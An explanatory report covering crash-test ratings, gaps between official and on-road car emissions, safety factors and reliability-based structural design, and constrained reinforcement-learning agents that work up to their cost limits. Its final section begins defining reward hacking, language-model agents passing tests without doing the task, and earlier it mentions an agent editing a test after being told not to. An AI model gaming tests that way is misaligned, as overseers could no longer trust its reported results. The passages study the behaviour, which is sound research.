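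Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that 48,352 more people would have died from 1999 to 2024 if the share of cars rated good in each of the institute's five main crash tests had stayed at its starting level. The table gives the figures for the frontal tests. Effectiveness is how much lower the death rate was in good-rated vehicles than in all other rated vehicles, as a percentage.

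| Frontal test | Estimated lives saved | Effectiveness, with seat belt | Effectiveness, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent overlap | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Small overlap, passenger side | 185 | 3% | 16% |

The passenger-side figures are low partly because the test is recent. The researchers also counted deaths among everyone in the front seats, most of whom would have been drivers, so even a large benefit to passengers would have barely changed the total.

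These estimates are less reliable than Teoh and Monfort's because they do not adjust for driver age, driver sex or vehicle weight. Schumacher and colleagues also found a larger effect for the driver-side test, even though they compared good-rated cars with all others, not just poor ones, which should have made the effect smaller. Part of their figure may therefore reflect who buys these cars and how they drive. In both studies, IIHS was assessing its own programme.

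### Tolerances in the old European fuel test

European fuel figures show a much larger difference between test and road. Since 2009 the European Union (EU) has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. The limit applies to results from a laboratory test, which until 2017 was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to how much of a given fuel it burns, so the same test also produced the official fuel consumption figure.

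The NEDC was a gentle 20-minute drive on rollers with the air conditioning off, and its rules gave carmakers considerable freedom. The laboratory could be at any temperature from 20 to 30 °C, and an engine that starts warmer uses less fuel. Technicians could fully charge the battery beforehand, so the engine did less work to recharge it. The manufacturer could then declare a CO2 value up to 4 per cent below the measured one, so a car measured at 124 g/km could have an official value of 120.

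All of this was legal, unlike a defeat device, which makes a car behave differently when it detects a test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, fully cleaned the exhaust only in the laboratory. That case concerned nitrogen oxides, which are toxic gases, rather than fuel consumption. Nobody can tell from average fuel figures whether a particular car broke the law.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared official CO2 values with fuel records that drivers enter on a German website. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that on-road emissions exceeded official ones by 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016.

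Fixed tolerances cannot by themselves explain this growth in the gap. If every manufacturer had always declared 4 per cent less than it measured, the gap would have been the same each year. If the test had only been too gentle, the gap would already have been large in 2001. Either carmakers learned to use more of the freedom the test rules allowed, or cars changed in ways that helped more in the laboratory than on the road. For example, an engine that switches off whenever the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway.

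The timing suggests that the EU limits contributed to the gap between official and real-world CO2 values. The gap averaged about 18 per cent in 2009, according to ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2024), so it grew by less than 2 percentage points a year before the limits and by almost 3 a year afterwards. But it was already growing before 2009, and taxes based on official CO2 values also rewarded low test results.

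### The newer test and on-board fuel meters

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began replacing the NEDC in 2017. It is longer and faster, corrects for energy drawn from the battery, and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues put the gap between official and real-world values at 30 per cent with the NEDC and about 8 per cent with the WLTP. Drivers and traffic were the same in both comparisons, so most of the old gap must have come from the test procedure. The comparison does not show how much of it came from the test's tolerances and how much from its gentle driving.

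New cars in the EU have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from 7.8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. For petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that cannot be plugged in, the gap between official and real-world fuel use rose from 18 to 19 per cent. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, had earlier objected that ICCT's driver-reported data were not fully representative, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The gap in the meter readings is 5 to 7 percentage points larger than in the drivers' records, probably because those records include few company cars.

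The gap also varies between brands, from about 9 per cent for Toyota to 26 per cent for Renault and Fiat. This does not prove that Renault and Fiat tuned their cars more closely to the test, because their customers may drive differently and Toyota sells many hybrids. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a study by European Commission researchers, links differences in on-road emissions to a car's mass and engine power.

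### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on its engine or on a battery charged from the mains. Its official CO2 value is an average of its emissions in the two modes, weighted by a utility factor, the share of distance that regulators expect drivers to cover using the charged battery. Suppose a car emits 150 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the utility factor is 80 per cent, the official value is 30 g/km. If an owner drives only 20 per cent of the distance on the battery, the car emits an average of 120 g/km, four times the official value.

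Measured differences have been at least this large. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids exceeded their official values by 265 per cent in 2021 and 401 per cent in 2023, mainly because people drove on electricity much less than the factor assumes. In September 2026 the European Environment Agency (EEA) published meter data for cars registered in 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by a campaign group, gives averages of 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the test. Combustion cars averaged 169 g/km on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted 14 per cent less.

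A plug-in hybrid's utility factor, the share of driving assumed to be electric, rises with its electric range, so a manufacturer can lower the official emissions value by fitting a bigger battery even if buyers rarely charge the car. According to T&E, the average electric range rose by 25 per cent between 2021 and 2023, yet on-road emissions rose by 5 per cent. The EU lowered the utility factor in 2025 and scheduled another correction for 2027, which ACEA has campaigned to cancel.

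### Whether emissions fell

On-road emissions from new cars fell, but by much less than official emissions. The table gives changes in the averages that Díaz and colleagues estimated.

| Registration years | Cars included | Official CO2 | On-road CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2020 | All | −26% | −12% |
| 2018–2023 | All | −28% | −15% |
| 2018–2023 | All except zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

The 1 per cent figure may be too pessimistic. The estimates for combustion cars use drivers' records up to 2020 and on-board meters from 2021. The meters give higher results, so switching to them hides part of any improvement. The comparison for 2009 to 2020 relies mainly on drivers' records throughout, and in that period on-road emissions fell less than half as much as official ones.

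These figures do not show how much emissions would have fallen without the EU limits, because fuel prices, taxes and subsidies for electric cars also changed. Battery cars account for most of the recent on-road reduction. They produce no exhaust CO2 in the laboratory or on the road, so selling more of them to meet a limit does not widen the gap between the two. In 2025 they made up 18.9 per cent of new cars, and the official average fell to 96.7 g/km, according to the EEA.

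The EU is also considering using the meter readings to adjust the limits. From 2030, a manufacturer whose gap had grown could face a stricter target to make up for the excess. Tuning a car to the laboratory test would then bring less benefit, much as strengthening only the driver's side brought less benefit once IIHS rated both sides.

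## Safety factors and reliability-based design

Engineers restore margin to a design by writing it into the limits. A safety factor sets the margin as a fixed ratio, while reliability-based design limits the calculated probability of failure. Similarly, carmakers strengthened the passenger side of their cars once IIHS rated it, because the rating added a missing requirement to the specification.

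### The factor of 1.5 for aircraft

An aircraft's limit load is the highest load its designers expect in service. US regulations require the structure to carry 1.5 times this load without breaking. Under the same rule, the tie rod would have to carry 150 kN instead of 100 kN, and the lightest rod would have an area of 600 mm² instead of 400 mm².

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) traces the factor of 1.5 to the US Air Corps. Designers in the early 1920s used a factor of about 2.0. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. It chose 1.5 because aircraft whose designs implied that factor were already flying safely. A popular story instead attributes the number to the ratio of aluminium's breaking strength to its yield strength. That ratio was 1.55 for one alloy,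 but the Air Corps had chosen the factor before it began using that alloy. The ratio for other aircraft materials of the period ranged from 1.25 to 1.85.

The factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the calculation assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. Zipay and colleagues regard it as luck if the extra strength prevents a failure in those cases. An optimiser can exploit mistakes in the analysis. Requiring a checkerboard structure to carry 1.5 times the load in the computer model, for example, would not have made a real one safe.

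Loads above the limit are rare but do occur. In 1966 a gust well above the design limit broke up a Boeing 707 over Gotemba, Japan. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP fell more than 30,000 feet (9,100 m) in under two and a half minutes and experienced up to 5 g before the crew regained control. Large airliners usually have a limit of 2.5 g, so with a safety factor of 1.5 they only have to withstand 3.75 g at full weight. Either this aircraft was stronger than the rules required, or it was light enough that the forces on it at 5 g were much smaller than they would have been at full weight.

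Lowering the safety factor reduces structural weight less than proportionally. Zipay and colleagues estimate, from data on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, that weight is proportional to the factor raised to the power 0.604. In their simple model of the risk, loads follow a bell curve centred on zero and the structure breaks at exactly the factored load. The table applies both formulas to an aircraft whose limit load is three standard deviations from the mean.

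| Safety factor | Structural weight | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | – | 3 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% less | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% less | 88 in a million |

In this model, reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 saves about a tenth of the weight and makes failure 26 times as likely.

NASA's minimum safety factor for metal spacecraft structures is 1.4. The value comes from a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned military space plane. The study combined it with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. Later programmes kept the 1.4 but reduced the yield factor to 1.0. They recovered some of the lost margin by controlling the loads, for example by updating the ascent software on the day of launch and restricting how the vehicle flew during re-entry.

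### Partial factors in building codes

Engineers can predict the weight of a concrete floor more accurately than the weight of the people and furniture on it. Modern building codes therefore use partial factors, which are separate safety factors for different sources of uncertainty. The Eurocodes, Europe's structural design standards, multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and imposed loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.50. Another factor can reduce the assumed strength of a material.

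Safety factors rest partly on "long experience of building tradition" and partly on statistics from experiments and field observations (Gillott, Davison and Densley Tingley, 2025, *Reserve capacity and vertical extension potential in steel framed buildings*). For the statistical part, code writers choose a target reliability, calculate how reliable typical members would be with trial factors, and adjust the factors until most members come close to the target. They do this for individual members, not whole structures (Beck, 2020, *Optimal Design of Redundant Structural Systems*).

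As engineers learned more about steel, they could use smaller safety factors. In Britain, the overall factor fell from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 under the Eurocode that replaced the earlier code in 2010, according to *Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (Moynihan and Allwood, 2014).

Nominal loads and strengths contain allowances of their own. A typical office floor in Gillott and colleagues' study has a permanent load of 3.7 kN/m² and a specified imposed load of 3.3 kN/m². Partial factors raise the total from 7.0 to 9.9 kN/m², an increase of 42 per cent. Surveys of buildings in use found an average imposed load of only 0.63 kN/m², so the floor's design load is about 2.3 times the total load it carries on an average day. Part of this allowance is necessary, because the floor must also survive rare events such as a crowded party. Steel is also usually stronger than its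 nominal value. Tests of a grade with a nominal yield strength of 355 MPa gave an average of 402 MPa.

### Unused strength in real buildings

Many buildings have far more strength than these factors require. Moynihan and Allwood examined the designs of 23 steel-framed buildings from three leading British engineering firms and calculated how much of its permitted capacity each beam used. That capacity already includes the safety factors, so a beam at 1 would just meet the code. The average across 10,130 beams was 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by mass. Columns averaged 0.49. About 39 per cent of the beams used less than a fifth of their capacity, and only 18 per cent used more than four-fifths.

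The true average was probably somewhat higher than 0.40. The study left out beams that seemed to be overloaded, assuming that engineers had later replaced them with larger ones. These made up more than half of the 2,657 excluded beams. If 1,330 of the replacements used 90 per cent of their capacity, the average would be 0.46. The study also did not check floor vibration, which governed the design of large areas in three buildings.

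Moynihan and Allwood attribute most of the unused strength to rationalisation, the practice of repeating a few beam sizes to save labour. In a typical building, the five most common sizes accounted for 78 per cent of the beams. Engineers told them that repetition made steel cheaper to buy and reduced mix-ups on site. One building had an average utilisation ratio of 0.90, and its engineer said there had been enough time to design it thoroughly and no late changes.

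*Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study, disputes this explanation. It found an average utilisation of about 0.65, weighted by mass, with 36 per cent of the steel unused. If engineers were mainly saving labour by repeating sizes, beams in buildings with a regular layout should be closer to their limits, but the researchers found no such pattern. The price of a building made no difference either. Utilisation values clustered around 0.8, and the number of beams dropped sharply above that. Dunant and colleagues concluded that engineers deliberately stay below 0.8 in case the client changes the requirements later.

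The test of rationalisation was indirect, because it inferred a building's regularity from its mix of steel sections. The two explanations are also compatible, since an engineer can design the most heavily loaded beam to 0.8 and then use the same size for its neighbours. MEICON (2022), a project on reducing energy use in construction, surveyed structural engineers and found wide variation in practice and no consensus on how efficiently to use material.

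Dunant and colleagues also found that typical use was 0.76 in buildings designed with a computer model of the whole frame, compared with 0.64 in those designed by hand. This suggests that designing with software leaves less strength unused, but other differences may have contributed. All 11 computer-designed buildings were educational and designed in 2012 or later, while most of the hand-designed ones were commercial and older.

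Even a program that selects the lightest permitted member leaves some strength unused, because steelmakers sell only certain sizes. Gillott and colleagues simulated the columns of 11,252 office buildings and found that the lightest columns allowed by the Eurocodes could carry on average 10 per cent more load than required. The reserve exceeded 30 per cent when the designer left out optional load reductions or aimed for a ratio of required load to capacity of 0.8.

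### The reliability index

A safety factor does not by itself determine how likely a part is to fail, because that also depends on how much loads and strengths vary. Let a part's strength R have mean μ_R and standard deviation σ_R, and let the load S have mean μ_S and standard deviation σ_S. The part fails when R − S is negative. If strength and load are independent, the reliability index is

β = (μ_R − μ_S)/√(σ_R² + σ_S²)

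The reliability index β is the mean margin between strength and load, divided by the standard deviation of that margin. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Suppose the tie rod's metal has a mean strength of 250 MPa, the mean load is 100 kN, and both have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. An area of about 525 mm² gives the rod a mean strength of 131.4 kN with a standard deviation of 6.6 kN, so β is 31.4/8.26, or 3.8, and the failure probability is about 7 in 100,000. The table compares this rod with others and shows what happens if the load's standard deviation is really 10 per cent.

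| Area (mm²) | Ratio of mean strength to mean load | β, load varies by 5% | Failures per million | β, load varies by 10% | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 525 | 1.31 | 3.8 | 72 | 2.6 | 4,400 |
| 589 | 1.47 | 5.3 | 0.06 | 3.8 | 72 |
| 600 | 1.50 | 5.5 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 32 |

The 525 mm² rod is about 60 times as likely to fail under the more variable load as under the steadier one. Restoring its β to 3.8 takes 12 per cent more metal. A safety factor of 1.5 is more than adequate for either load, but for the steadier one it uses 14 per cent more metal than a target β of 3.8 requires.

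*Structural reliability and redundancy factor for bridge infrastructures* (Gerussi and Broccardo, 2025) gives the targets for three classes of structure as 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3. With 5 per cent variation in both load and strength, these would require rods of 506, 525 and 545 mm². Each step up uses about 4 per cent more metal and reduces the failure probability by a factor of about seven or eight.

Most parts depend on more than two uncertain quantities. The first-order reliability method extends the index to such cases:

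1. It converts each quantity to a scale on which the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and transforms any that are not normally distributed so that they are.
2. It considers every combination of values at which the part is just about to fail. Together these form the failure surface.
3. It finds the point on this surface closest to the origin. The distance to that point is β.
4. It treats the surface as flat near that point, which makes the failure probability Φ(−β).

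Sørensen and Thoft-Christensen define the index this way in *Structural Optimization with Reliability Constraints*. The closest point, called the design point, is the most likely combination of values that causes failure. For the 525 mm² rod, it combines a strength 3.0 standard deviations below its mean with a load 2.3 standard deviations above its mean, where both equal 111.5 kN.

Code writers can derive partial factors from such a point. Here the load factor would be 1.115, since 111.5 kN is 11.5 per cent above the mean, and the strength factor would be 1.18. Their product is 1.31, the ratio in the table. Real codes apply their factors to cautious nominal values instead of means, so those factors are not directly comparable with these. The method is exact for the tie rod, whose failure surface is a straight line, but approximate when the surface is curved.

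### Optimising to a reliability limit

Reliability-based design optimisation adds the index to the optimisation problem:

minimise f(x), subject to gₖ(x) ≤ 0 for every k and β(x) ≥ βₜ

where βₜ is the target. Kharmanda and Antypas (2018), in *Reliability-based design optimization using optimum safety factors for large-scale problems*, describe the usual procedure as two nested searches. The outer search changes the design, and for every design it tries, the inner search looks for the design point. If the outer search tries 50 designs and the inner one needs 20 structural analyses each time, the program has to run 1,000 analyses.

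The inner search can take two forms. The reliability index approach measures the distance from the mean to the failure surface and compares it with βₜ. The performance measure approach fixes the distance at βₜ and searches for the most harmful combination of values at that distance from the mean. The design is acceptable if the part survives that combination.

Sequential optimisation and reliability assessment, or SORA, avoids nesting by alternating between the two tasks. With a target of 3.8 and 5 per cent variation in both load and strength, it would work as follows for the tie rod:

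1. An ordinary optimisation with mean values gives an area of 400 mm².
2. For this rod, the most harmful combination at a distance of 3.8 is a strength of 216.4 MPa and a load of 113.4 kN.
3. A second optimisation with these values gives 524.2 mm².
4. For the new rod, the most harmful combination is 212.2 MPa and 111.5 kN.
5. A third optimisation gives 525.5 mm², and further rounds change almost nothing.

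In effect, SORA calculates partial factors for the particular design. Kharmanda and Antypas provide a formula for calculating these factors directly, so the program has to solve only one optimisation problem to find the design point. They warn that designs based on ordinary partial factors may be reliable enough but not optimal.

Kharmanda and Antypas recommend reliability-based optimisation because ordinary optima are "pushed to the design constraint boundary". However, the reliability-based optimum also sits on a limit. The 525 mm² rod has a β of exactly 3.8 because any larger value would have added weight. Its margin covers the variation the engineer described, but not errors in that description.

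The failure probability depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its width. Engineers often describe the largest load in a year with a Gumbel distribution, in which very high values are more common than in a normal distribution. If the rod's load follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the failure probability rises from 7 in 100,000 to about 7 in 10,000. Measuring the lower probability directly would be impractical, because an engineer would have to observe about 100,000 rods to see seven failures.

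### Designing with less reliance on probabilities

In the NASA paper *Strict Constraint Feasibility in Analysis and Design of Uncertain Systems*, Crespo, Giesy and Kenny (2006) propose a measure that does not need a probability distribution. Their parametric safety margin is the distance the uncertain quantities can move from their nominal values before the design violates a constraint. It is zero if a constraint is active under nominal conditions. Unlike the robust counterpart, which is solved to find a design that tolerates a given uncertainty set, this method is used to find the largest set that a given design tolerates.

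To calculate the margin, the engineer chooses the shape of the set, such as equal percentage errors in load and strength, and enlarges it until it touches the failure region. The 525 mm² rod can tolerate both a load 13.6 per cent too high and a strength 13.6 per cent too low. The 400 mm² rod can tolerate no such error. This comparison depends on the chosen shape but not on the distributions. If the load could be wrong by twice as large a percentage as the strength, the 525 mm² rod would tolerate errors of 18.9 per cent in load and 9.5 per cent in strength.

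Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *Robust Design Optimization via Failure Domain Bounding*, use the margin to put an upper bound on the failure probability. The rod survives every combination of values inside the set, so it can fail only when the actual values lie outside the set, which has a probability of 1.3 per cent if both quantities vary by 5 per cent. An engineer who later learns that the load varies by 10 per cent can recalculate the bound, which rises to 18 per cent, without another search. Both bounds are correct but far above the actual failure probabilities of 0.007 and 0.44 per cent. Crespo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be large and suggest reducing it by adjusting the shape of the set.

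Variance-based design, which the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi made popular, tries to reduce the variation in a product's performance. Taguchi objected to treating every product inside its limits as equally good. He measured the loss from a product as proportional to (y − T)², where y is its performance and T is the target. For products with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average loss is then proportional to

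(μ − T)² + σ²

A designer can often reduce σ without buying more precise materials or machines. A small error dz in some dimension changes performance by (dy/dz)·dz, so the designer chooses a setting where dy/dz is small, then uses another variable to bring the mean back to the target. For example, dy/dz is small at the best thickness of pipe insulation.

A design whose stress varies less can still fail more often. Suppose that stress has a mean of 200 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa in one design, and a mean of 240 MPa and a standard deviation of 5 MPa in another. If the limit is 250 MPa, the first design exceeds it 0.6 per cent of the time and the second 2.3 per cent. A designer who reduces variance therefore still needs a constraint on strength. Crespo and colleagues combine the two by minimising variation in performance among designs that satisfy every constraint throughout the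 uncertainty set.

### When an optimiser removes the unused strength

Moynihan and Allwood estimate that designers could remove 36 per cent of the steel in the beams they studied with no loss of safety. The lighter buildings would still meet the code, but their beams would be more likely to fail. If the 525 mm² tie rod represents a member that just meets its code, a rod using 80 per cent of its permitted capacity has an area of 657 mm² and a β of 6.7. Its calculated failure probability is about 1 in 100 billion, which is negligible compared with 7 in 100,000.

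The effect on a whole building depends on how many members are at their limits. For example, a building might have 100 beams with the same variation as the rod, 18 of them exactly at the limit and the rest at half their capacity. If the beams vary independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.13 per cent. If an optimiser trims all 100 to the limit, the chance rises to 0.72 per cent. About 3 per cent more metal in each beam would bring it back to 0.13 per cent, so most of the saving remains in this calculation, which assumes that the engineer has described the variation correctly.

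Whether existing safety factors are still sufficient depends on how code writers chose them. Statistical calibration can allow for members designed right to their limits. Long experience is a weaker guide, because it comes largely from buildings in which most members had strength to spare, and a building with every beam at its limit may not be as safe.

Gerussi and Broccardo examine a bridge in which every member has exactly the target reliability, as an optimiser with a separate reliability limit for each member would produce. If the failure of any one member brings down the structure, the structure is less reliable than its members and misses the target. They call this the "code paradox". The table gives the factor by which each member's mean strength must change for the whole structure to reach a target of 3.8. The three members' loads rise and fall together, but their strengths vary independently.

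| Structure of three members | Required change in strength |
|---|---|
| Fails if any member fails | × 1.047 |
| Mixed | × 0.999 |
| Fails only if all members fail | × 0.797 |

Some real layouts need a larger correction. Gerussi and Broccardo studied standard concrete overpasses on an Italian motorway, in which some beams rest on notched joints called Gerber saddles, and the failure of any saddle counts as a collapse. For one common type, every component would need to be 11 to 15 per cent stronger, depending on how many beam failures are assumed to cause a collapse. The calculation ignores the difference between components that break suddenly and those that stretch first.

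US bridge rules adjust for redundancy, with factors of 1.05 for members with no backup, 1.0 for ordinary members and 0.95 for highly redundant ones. The Eurocodes do not set an explicit reliability target for whole structures.

Designers can instead apply the reliability limit to the structure as a whole, but the optimiser may still remove spare members. Sørensen and Thoft-Christensen minimised the weight of an offshore platform with 48 members in seven groups, subject to a limit on the reliability of the whole platform. The optimiser reduced the cross-sections of two groups to zero, removing 12 members. It cut the cross-sections of another eight members to 2.7, compared with 105 to 271 in the remaining groups. These members added too little calculated reliability to justify their weight. The calculation covered variation in loads and strengths, but not events such as the loss of a member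 in a collision.

The definition of failure also affects a design's weight. In the same study, a steel frame was 12 per cent heavier when failure meant that any two elements had yielded than when it meant that the frame had collapsed.

### Human error and damage

Many structures fail for reasons that these calculations leave out, such as design mistakes, bad workmanship, vehicle impacts and unanticipated loads. Beck represents these with a latent failure probability, a fixed chance that a member fails however strong it is. If this chance is 1 in 10,000 for the tie rod, its total failure probability is about 1.7 in 10,000, and adding metal cannot bring it below 1 in 10,000.

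A second rod that can carry the whole load alone can reduce this risk. If errors affect the two rods independently, the chance that both fail from them is 1 in 100 million. Beck used an optimiser to size two bars and determine whether to keep the second one. When the latent failure probability was lower than the target failure probability, designs with and without redundancy were equivalent. When it was higher, the optimal design always had a backup, because no single bar could meet the target. The latent failure probability affected the result more than any other quantity studied, including the material's brittleness and the correlation between the two bars' strengths.

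Redundancy helps much less when one error affects both members. Two rods made from the same faulty batch of steel, or designed with the same calculation error, may fail together. Beck cites the wind that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 as an unanticipated load that affected a large group of members at once. The latent probability is also hard to estimate, and the two-bar example is deliberately simple.

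Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2025) conclude in *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design* that minimising material inherently reduces redundancy. Fail-safe optimisation can restore it, as in Ambrozkiewicz's damaged cantilevers, but the number of cases to check grows quickly. For example, a structure with 20 members has 190 possible pairs of members that could be lost.

Most fail-safe optimisation programs also treat the damage as if it happened slowly. When a member breaks suddenly, the structure drops past its new resting position, and in a simple elastic structure the extra deflection can briefly reach twice its final value. Design guidelines therefore recommend dynamic calculations, but Whiteside and colleagues found that optimisation programs often omit them.

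Engineers have traditionally relied on inspection and testing to catch errors, and a large safety factor is a poor substitute. Zipay and colleagues describe how engineers came to use a factor of 2.0 to justify not testing spacecraft parts. The number spread from particular NASA projects until some engineers treated it as a general rule. NASA's Constellation programme later stated that no factor removes the need for tests, and that engineers must decide each case separately.

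Because inspection is imperfect, Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues argue in *Optimal redundancy allocation and quality control in structural systems* (2025) that designers should choose the amounts of redundancy and quality control together. Redundancy is not always worth its cost. One analysis that Beck cites found that protecting iconic bridges against terrorist bombs may not be cost-effective when the probability of an attack is below about 1 in 10,000.

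## Experiments on AI systems given limits and tests

Researchers can give an AI agent a limit on harm, much as an engineer gives a bracket a limit on stress, and measure how close to the limit the trained agent works. They can also give an agent a test to pass, then check whether it did the task or only passed the test. Causing the full amount of harm allowed breaks no rule, unlike editing the test after being told not to.

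### Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, usually in a simulation, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to higher reward. Safety Gym (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, helped to standardise a version with a second score, called cost. A robot might earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost of 1 for every time step it spends in a hazard zone. The problem is then to

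maximise R, subject to C ≤ d

where R and C are the average total reward and cost of an episode (one attempt at the task) and d is the limit. Many experiments use episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards.

The Lagrangian method combines the two scores into one objective, R − λ(C − d). Here λ is the multiplier from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the price of cost in units of reward. Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the program adjusts it during training, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains:

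1. The agent runs some episodes, and the program records their reward and cost.
2. The program changes the agent's behaviour to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises. If it is below, λ falls, but never below zero.
4. The program returns to step 1.

The multiplier λ can settle only when the average cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the average cost stays below the limit. In theory, then, a fully trained agent's average cost equals the limit whenever the limit reduces the reward it can earn.

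The cost often swings above and below the limit because λ reacts only after the cost has changed. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note that the exact best response for λ is always an extreme value because the objective is linear in λ. They change the objective to avoid jumps between extremes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and reduces the swings with a better controller.

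### Whether agents settle at the limit

Some trained agents settle near the limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents with seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. For three of the methods, including the Lagrangian one, cost stayed close to the limit of 25 under most training settings.

There were several exceptions. On two of the easiest tasks, even an agent trained without a limit stayed below the limit of 25, so the constraint was inactive. On two others, a Lagrangian agent built on a different learning algorithm had average costs of only 5.4 and 0.4. On a hard walking task, agents trained with the limit from the start left much of their allowance unused, while agents that first learned the task without a limit used more of it and earned more reward. No margin had been required, so the unused allowance was a failure of the search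 to find a better solution.

The ordinary Lagrangian method kept its average cost within the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but earned the highest reward of any safe agent in only two. The method that earned the highest reward most often did so in eight combinations and stayed within the limit in 17.

### Single runs that exceed the limit

The limit applies to an average over many episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that meeting such a limit does not guarantee that each run stays within it. The tie rod with no margin exceeded its limit half the time because its load varied evenly around the average. An agent's costs can be much more lopsided. If nine episodes in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 250, the average exactly meets a limit of 25. Only a tenth of episodes exceed that limit, but they do so by a factor of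 ten.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) therefore measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. For agents trained with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, this figure was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the agents also exceeded the limit on average. The one algorithm that met the limit on average had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth as much reward as the best agents. The agents trained for a million steps, compared with 500 million in the *CRAX* experiments, so longer training might have reduced their average costs.

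Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in one task. Each row of the table covers one trained agent over 100 episodes.

| Hazards | Average reward | Episodes over the limit of 25 | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 397 |

The penalty weight λ stayed at 0.06 in all five cases, so training did not steer the agents towards the limit. The agent with two hazards rarely exceeded the limit, but it also earned no reward.

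Two of the three ways of going wrong appear here. An agent whose average cost is at the limit has no slack, so some of its runs exceed the limit. The very costly episodes are a weakness the specification does not cover, because a limit on the average does not restrict the spread. Abrupt failure cannot appear in these tasks, because each extra step in a hazard adds the same cost whether or not the robot has passed its limit.

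### What tighter limits cost in reward

Tomilin and colleagues trained Lagrangian agents with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased reward. Similarly, in convex engineering problems such as the tie rod, each equal increase in margin worsens the objective more than the last.

Agents can avoid bad episodes with little loss of reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with a penalty on the predicted safety cost of the worst outcomes. These agents earned 9 per cent less reward than one kind of ordinary Lagrangian agent, but their cost was zero, compared with an average of 548 for the ordinary agents. In a hopping task, an agent with a similar penalty applied to average cost earned slightly more than the best ordinary agents and was far safer, although reward varied widely between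 training runs.

A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one, as an engineer might lower a bracket's allowed stress. In the running task, training one kind of Lagrangian agent with a limit of 10 kept even its worst episodes within the real limit of 25. Its reward was 41 per cent lower than that of the agents with the special penalty, although this comparison is based on one training run.

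No remedy worked on navigation tasks with many hazards. Tetteh and Fleming compared 17 versions of an agent on one such task, most of them with stricter or tail-aware constraints. As the penalties increased, reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had constraint costs above about 130. This may be because the hazards lie where the robot has to go to earn its reward.

When an agent earns less reward under a safety limit, the limit is not always the cause. Tomilin and colleagues raised the reward of three safety methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81 by changing one general training setting. Yu and colleagues' agents met the cost limit in all six settings tested in a shooting game, and in several they had higher reward and lower cost than human players. Agents that are still far from the best possible behaviour can improve reward and cost at the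 same time.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from records of earlier training. In a simple navigation task, agents trained on records with changing cost limits earned more reward and broke their limits 8.5 to 9.7 percentage points less often than agents trained with a fixed limit. Adding a multiplier to the training lowered average cost in every task but one, but slightly reduced reward in some.

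### Language-model agents judged by tests

Programmers check code with automated tests that compare its output with expected answers. The tests cover only the cases someone wrote down, so code can pass them all and still be wrong. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a good score without doing the intended task.

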